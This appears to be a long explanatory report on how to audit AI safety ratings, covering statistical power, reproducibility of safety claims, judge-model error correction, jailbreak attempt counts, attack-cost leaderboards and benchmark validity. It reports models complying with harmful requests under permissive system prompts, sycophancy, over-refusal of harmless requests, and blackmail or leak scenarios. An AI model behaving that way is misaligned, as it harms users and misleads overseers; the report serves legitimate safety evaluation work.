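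There must be enough events to tell a good rating from a lucky one. Suppose an auditor compares two equally exposed groups, one well rated and one poorly rated. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% threshold, the auditor needs about this many events in total:

n = (1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (½ − p)²

Here p is the share of events expected in the well-rated group. If that group's true event rate is half the other group's, p is one third and n is about 70.

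| How much lower the well-rated group's true rate is | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25 |
| 50% | 70 |
| 33% | 190 |
| 12% | 1,900 |

Serious incidents that an auditor can attribute to a particular AI model may be too few to reveal any but the largest differences in safety. Minor failures, such as harmful answers that users complain about, are more common, but a model that produces few of them might still be dangerous in rare cases. Incidents with a shared cause also provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

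Finally, the rating should not affect whether anyone reports the event. In a survey that Daines and colleagues cite, company directors named a low governance rating as a reason to monitor more closely, which could uncover more accounting errors. Journalists and researchers may likewise look harder for failures in an AI model rated F. A rating that rewards openness, as RiskRubric's transparency pillar does, could have the opposite effect, because a developer that discloses more may also report more of its incidents. An auditor could count only incidents that would probably become known whatever the rating, such as a theft that the victim discovers, but this would leave even fewer events to analyse.

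## Re-running a safety test to see whether the score holds

An auditor can re-run a safety test without waiting for incidents. But for many published safety claims, outsiders lack something they would need to repeat the test.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. He used a six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the developer's test setting.

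Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different scales, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found that most claims fell short.

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a named benchmark. To re-run the test, a checker would need the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and the exact model version, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters. Claude Mythos Preview had a public technical report and two independent evaluations, but Anthropic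 redacted key parts of the risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that developers have good reason to keep some dangerous test material secret, but argue that a claim should not be used to justify a release if no reviewer can check it, even in confidence.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a short list of settings to report with every score. The list includes the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it adds the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. It leaves out the random seed and the hardware, so two testers who matched every item could still get slightly different answers.

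### A successful re-run of a capability test

Independent testers have had more success with capability scores. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own results for eight models:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
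| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

The developers reported seven of these scores themselves. Mistral's came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error. The largest result in either direction was 1, well below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

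The standard error for a single model is 2.7 points, so its score would have to be inflated by more than five points to cross that threshold. The average across all eight models is more precise: the published scores were 0.7 points higher than the re-run scores, with a standard error of about one point, so an average inflation of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely.

GPQA has a fixed answer key, so a checker doesn't need a judge model. Developers also know that outsiders can easily repeat the test, which gives them a reason to report their scores accurately. How accurately they report GPQA scores is therefore weak evidence of how accurately they report safety scores that nobody else can reproduce.

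### What a re-run has to hold fixed

A re-run of a safety test has to use the same model version, system prompt, safety filters, sampling settings, number of attempts and judge as the original.

The model version can be hard to identify. Grok 4.3's F5 score, for example, rose by 54 points in a month under the same name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, left out proprietary models partly because developers often update or retire them without notice. The study also found that harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions, which could stop an outside auditor partway through a test.

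The system prompt can make a model much more permissive. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests if the system prompt encouraged it. A re-run with a neutral system prompt might have missed this.

Safety filters can hide what a model is able to do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both before and after adding safeguards. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%. An auditor who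 tested only knowledge would have rated the two models about equally dangerous.

For sampling settings, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds:

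| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Across all 20 runs, 18–28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where a model should give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging.

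The overall score is much steadier than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. At temperature 1.0, about 93% of the labels for Llama's answers matched the most common label for that request. If the other 7% were independent of one another, a refusal rate based on 876 requests would have a standard error of √(0.07 / 876) ≈ 0.009, or about one percentage point. The changes matter more to an auditor who wants to know whether the model will ever comply with one particularly dangerous request. Larger models may behave differently from these four.

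The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. If an attack has probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses 392 because of a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the second had one.

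An auditor cannot correct for the number of attempts per request using the average success rate alone. Suppose Model A always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest, while Model B has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both score 10% with one attempt per request. With 20 attempts, Model A still scores 10%, but Model B scores 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

An earlier study of Llama 2 7B Chat reported a 31% success rate on 160 requests with one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues made 50 attempts at each request and found a rate of 83%. They also used a high temperature and a different judge, so the additional attempts may not explain the whole difference.

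### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge model can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. The reported unsafe rate combines correct detections with false alarms:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

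true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports unsafe rates of 8% for Model A and 6% for Model B. The corrected rates are:

Model A: (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

Model B: (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 ≈ 1.2%

Model A gives unsafe answers three times as often as Model B, although the reported rates look similar. The reason is that most of the answers the judge flags are safe:

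| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 35 | 12 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge flags | 32 | 11 |
| Safe answers that the judge flags | 48 | 49 |
| Total flagged | 80 | 60 |

This judge would report a rate of 5% even for a perfectly safe model. It overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above that, so safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are.

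A rater has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of answers. This adds uncertainty to the corrected rate, which has a standard error of about:

√( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁ ) / (a + b − 1)

Here r is the reported rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of answers in the test, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The human-labelled sample has m₀ safe answers and m₁ unsafe ones.

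With 2,000 test answers and a human-labelled sample of 200 safe and 200 unsafe answers, the 95% interval for Model A runs from 0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because safe answers are common. If humans labelled 2,000 safe answers instead of 200, the interval would narrow to between 1.8% and 5.3%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide how many answers of each kind to add.

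The difference between the two models is easier to estimate, because an error in the judge's estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates in the same direction. Even with the smaller human-labelled sample, the interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points. But this assumes the judge is equally accurate on both models. If its specificity were 0.97 on Model B's answers, Model B's true rate would be 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%, and the threefold difference would disappear.

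Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem. Two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the first model scores 46% and the second 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successful, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The researchers also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

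*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when a rater measures a judge's accuracy on one model and applies the correction to another. It measured judge quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In these tests, a shared correction could make the more accurate model look worse, with apparently high confidence.

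J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so when it is small, a slight error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. Fiedler advises raters to report J separately for each model. That requires human labels for every model in the ranking, which reduces the savings from using a judge model.

### How far judge models disagree

Two judges can agree often simply because most answers are refusals. Researchers therefore use kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

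kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Larsen used two judges that gave the same label 89.1% of the time. Their kappa was only 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. The result also changed with the judge, as 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B received more than one label with the first judge and 27.3% with the second.

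*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges, including two that follow the methods of public leaderboards. Their overall agreement (kappa) was about 0.23, and the reported values for individual pairs range from 0.03 to 0.67. Part of the disagreement was systematic. Some judges check whether the model complied with the request, while others check whether the answer falls into a listed category of harm. A model that agreed to a harmful request but gave useless instructions might fail with one kind of judge and pass with the other.

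Agreement also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judge models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A bank should therefore be careful with a safety rating that relies on a judge model alone.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under attack. The judge StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) that way. The researchers tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average these judges were right only slightly more than half the time. JailJudge's concordance with the human labels on Llama 3.1 8B's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

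These results make judges look worse than they would on a complete test, because the sample left out every answer that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to label. However, such false alarms can make up much of the reported attack success rate for a safe model. They also affected how attacks compared with each other. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

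Using several judges may not solve the problem. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong, so a rater still needs some human labels to find errors the judges share.

### New prompts and new attackers

Repeating a test with the published prompts also repeats any flaws in them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another team could have reproduced those figures exactly without learning whether either model was unsafe.

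A developer may also have trained its model on the published prompts. New prompts test for this, but the auditor first has to define which requests count as harmful and what the attacker is allowed to do. Otherwise, the new prompts may test something different from the published ones.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of 400 published prompts and 9% of 400 new ones. The standard error of the difference is:

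√(0.05 × 0.95/400 + 0.09 × 0.91/400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The four-point increase is 2.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new prompts may be harder, so the auditor should run both sets on other models too. If every model does about four points worse on the new prompts, they are probably harder. If only one does, its developer may have trained it on the published set.

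New attackers make the test harder still, since they can look for weaknesses that the original testers missed. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a model as broken in a subject area, such as cyber attacks, if a single reusable attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in that area. The score is the estimated cost of finding such an attack with FAR.AI's own tools:

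| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 (no such attack found) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 (no such attack found) |

The costs varied more than a hundredfold, and the $14,000 limit was about 240 times Grok's $58. Measuring cost also avoids part of the problem with counting attempts, because each additional attempt adds to the attacker's bill.

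The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, so the leaderboard cannot show which of the top two models is safer. A tester could calculate such a limit after N attempts that all fail, because they could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in N would succeed. To use invented numbers, if 42,000 attempts at $1 each all failed, that would be fewer than about 1 in 14,000, so finding a successful attack would cost at least about $14,000 on average.

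The costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, experts could find about ten times as many of these reusable attacks. The figures also depend on FAR.AI's tools, and they may fall if a developer cuts its prices, even if its safeguards stay the same. FAR.AI held back some attacks, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items, so outsiders cannot repeat the full test.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

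In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used scenarios that the other had not designed, so the exercise was closer to a test with new prompts than to a re-run. Neither company tried to reproduce the other's published scores.

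Anthropic and OpenAI both relaxed some of the filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models through the developer API instead of ChatGPT, which may have additional instructions and filters. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and ChatGPT users might have seen fewer failures.

In Anthropic's main test, an agent based on Claude held about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages, plus 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 then scored the behaviour without being told which model it was judging, although a model occasionally identified itself. On most of the tests, o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, meaning they agreed with or praised the user too much. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about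 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions for the agent. Anthropic also ran its own models without extended thinking but compared them with o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models, and its testers had more experience with Claude. The scores are therefore better suited to broad comparisons between models than to precise rankings.

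A Claude judge might give higher scores to answers written in Claude's style. Any such bias would have lowered o3's scores, which makes its good results more convincing. The poor results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on misuse call for more caution, but Anthropic's staff also reviewed conversations and found the models giving detailed help with clearly harmful requests.

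## Whether different safety scores measure the same thing

A safety score can be reproducible and still measure the wrong attribute. Researchers usually check construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to, in two ways borrowed from psychology. A score should correlate with other tests of the same attribute (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of different attributes, such as general ability (discriminant validity). A refusal test is probably not measuring refusal if it ranks models much as a maths exam does but quite differently from other refusal tests.

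The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give +1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one test and 2, 1, 4, 3 on another, each d² is 1 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept 48, dropping those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed, but safety tests with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero, so a buyer could get unrelated rankings from two tests of "bias". Desai and colleagues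 do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, since a trait such as bias may have several parts that vary separately.

Refusal and over-refusal tests worked as their designers intended. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is a good reason for an index to include both tests, as Artificial Analysis does.

### Scores that track general ability

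Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks merely restate general ability. Their title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and it served as each model's capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher was safer:

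| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

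For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. A developer could raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, but more capable models did worse on the sycophancy test.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on the same general-knowledge questions in two ways. One measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The other, the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

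If a safety score correlates highly with capability, a buyer learns little from it beyond how capable the model is. The safety attribute may still be real, because more capable models may cause fewer accidents. A test with a low correlation is not necessarily good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

Later work partly confirms these findings. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because of bias or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

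Scores on other tests correlate only weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' propensity for dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena scores. Tests that are independent of capability do not always agree with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found very low correlations among many such tests, although three jailbreak tests clearly agreed.

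The link between safety scores and capability also depends on which models are sampled. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared scores on two knowledge exams with how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, it rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when they added newer models. Neither change was statistically clear, so a rater should treat such correlations as provisional and recalculate them as new models come out.

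### Four tests of agent safety

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether one agent-safety score can substitute for another when a developer chooses a model. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024–25. R-Judge has a model label records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent resists prompt injections. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out multi-step harmful tasks.

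R-Judge's headline score has a flaw that simple algebra reveals. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. It misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of all records that are unsafe. This gives:

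F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so the unsafe share π is 0.527 and labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The flaw also affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled only 4% of the safe records because it flagged nearly everything, yet its other results imply an F1 of about 0.70. The two models differ much more in balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly. It is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, and always answering "unsafe" would score 0.50.

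For the comparison between benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used the share of safe records that each model labelled correctly. Only five models completed AgentDojo, but 18 completed the other three tests. These are the ranks of four of them:

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

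The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on random halves of each test. The scoring rules may explain part of it. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, may rank first partly because it fails at harmful tasks it doesn't refuse. On InjecAgent, only 116 of Llama's 300 answers were usable. Its score of 32% covers only those answers, and could be anywhere from 12% to 74% depending on how the rater counts the rest.

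Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores across 18 models. Their earlier result from seven models was a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the earlier result was already weak evidence.

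To find links that general knowledge could not explain, they also removed from each ranking the part that the models' ranks on the knowledge exams predicted, then correlated what was left. The strongest remaining correlation, +0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm and a separate test of 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three known jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harm, so convergent validity requires this kind of agreement. The correlation is weak evidence about safety in general, since AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

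The estimate of 0.72 is also imprecise. When Wang and colleagues resampled the developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no valid AgentHarm result, and the correlation could be as low as 0.46 depending on what they would have scored.

### HELM Safety and the search for a single attribute

HELM Safety, the Stanford ranking, averages five benchmarks, four of which include harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusing such requests is a single attribute. Three of the four datasets were of little use for this because the 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the prompts, so the scores no longer separate safer models from less safe ones. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

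A model might fail one group of prompts because they are harder, or because they depend on a different attribute. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps to tell these explanations apart:

1. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, and mark every answer as a pass or a failure. HarmBench gave 81 rows and 398 columns.
2. Give each model an ability θ. Give each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the prompt separates models of higher and lower ability.
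3. Calculate the probability of a pass as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).
4. Hide 20% of the answers, choose the values of θ, a and b that best fit the rest, and predict the hidden answers.
5. Give each model several abilities, such as one for each type of prompt, and see whether the predictions improve.

A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt whose difficulty equals the model's ability. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

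Stewart and colleagues measured the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The last column converts each log-loss back into a typical probability:

| Abilities per model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, by type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
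| Seven, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types are direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Using three abilities gave better predictions than using one in all five random splits of the data. The copyright prompts differed most from the rest, correlating at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two types, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model could therefore pass because it doesn't know the song lyrics a user requests.

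The case for separating the other two types is weaker. Without the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. On the full data, the one-ability formula used in that comparison fitted the training data worse than a less flexible version with the same discrimination for every prompt, so the software probably missed the best values. This does not undermine the main result, because with equal discrimination throughout, three abilities still predicted better than one, with a log-loss of 0.263 compared with 0.330.

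### Prompts that seem to favour one developer

If HarmBench measured only one attribute, two models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands of similar ability and combined the results for each prompt into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

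In each band, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that passed and failed, C and D are the same counts for Anthropic, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means that the two developers' models had equal odds of passing. To set the threshold for flagging a prompt, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. With this threshold, a table without real differences would have a 5% chance of producing at least one flagged prompt.

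The test flagged 13 of the 398 prompts, but only one flag remained when Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of the three types of prompt. Averaging the types into one overall score could explain the difference. If two developers' models had the same overall score, but one developer's models did better on copyright prompts and worse on the rest, many copyright prompts would seem to favour that developer. Matching the models on copyright ability would remove this pattern.

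However, a real difference between developers would disappear in the same way. If a developer had trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests, their estimated copyright ability would already include the effect, so the fall from 13 flags to one does not show that the developers are equally safe in every area. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the original count.

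### Weighting failures by how common each request is

Even separate scores for each type of request do not show how often users would receive harmful answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. An average of such rates depends on how many prompts of each kind the test's designers happened to write. Yu and colleagues propose weighting each failure rate by how common the request is in real use:

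expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on company policies and regulations, using request shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The main text of the paper swaps the results for violence and sexual content, so the figures here follow its appendix. The last two columns give the expected number of harmful requests answered per 10,000 requests of all kinds:

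| Category | Requests per 10,000 | Claude 3 Opus refuses | Llama 3 8B refuses | Opus answers | Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | 97.8% | 90.0% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 14 | 91.0% | 82.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Violence and extremism | 79 | 82.8% | 79.3% | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Sexual content | 593 | 68.8% | 80.2% | 185.0 | 117.4 |
| Plain average or total | 691 | 85.1% | 82.9% | 200.0 | 136.8 |

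Claude 3 Opus has the higher average refusal rate, but it would answer nearly 50% more harmful requests. Yu and colleagues' claim that their method preserves the ranking of models is true within each category, but not when a rater adds the categories up.

The weighted total is not obviously the better guide, because sexual content dominates it and the formula doesn't account for severity. Opus would be ahead again if a failure in any of the other three categories counted more than about 15 times as much as one on sexual content, but someone has to choose that multiplier. Yu and colleagues also want raters to include severity, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those justified their levels properly.

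Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that this formula would give them almost no weight, even though one successful request could be catastrophic. WildChat's users may also differ from those of a bank or a school, so an organization would do better to use its own logs.

Weighting by the number of users also changes what a safety score measures, from the rate of failure to the total potential harm. In a test of scenarios involving teenagers' suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short in 12.5% of cases. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because ChatGPT reaches far more teenagers. The total matters to a public health agency, but the rate per conversation is more useful to a school choosing between the two models.

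### When a composite rating is reasonable

Wang and colleagues expected their benchmarks to disagree, because resisting prompt injections and refusing harmful tasks are different behaviours. As with ESG ratings, low agreement may reflect a difference in scope rather than an error by either rater. A composite score can usefully combine such measures. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated.

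Buyers who use AI safety ratings often have very different needs, and averaging a model's scores can hide differences that matter to them. GPT-4.1 nano ranked first of 18 models on InjecAgent but 13th on AgentHarm. A company whose agent reads incoming email should care most about prompt injections, which InjecAgent tests. A company worried that its own customers will request harmful tasks should give more weight to AgentHarm.

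HELM Safety's stated purpose was to standardise public reporting, and Kaiyom and colleagues warned from the start that it could not designate a model as safe. They also noted that the top scores might be close to saturation. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but they object to using it as evidence that one model is safer in a particular respect.

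The separate scores can still depend on the type of attack. Kaiyom and colleagues ran HarmBench on nine models with and without automatically generated text designed to break their safeguards. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.898 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.727. With it, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.602, below Llama's 0.630.

### What agreement cannot show

Two tests may agree because they share an error. Suppose they measure unrelated attributes but use the same judge model, which is too lenient towards some models' style of writing. If the judge's errors add as much variation to each score as the attribute itself does, the correlation between the tests will be:

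shared variation / total variation = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

A reader could easily take this as evidence that the tests measure the same thing.

Desai and colleagues found signs of such an effect. They used regression to compare how well a shared label and a shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks. When they distinguished only between judge models and other scoring methods, the coefficient was 0.53 for the scoring method and −0.06 for the label. When they also separated multiple-choice tests from written answers with a fixed key, both predicted agreement, but the scoring method was still the stronger predictor (0.28 against 0.14). Errors by the judges could explain this, but the tests they score also require free-form answers, and some models may behave differently when they write at length.

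Composite ratings often use the same scorer for several benchmarks. HELM Safety uses the same two judge models for four of its five benchmarks, partly because other candidates refused to grade some harmful answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a usable grade for only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench answers.

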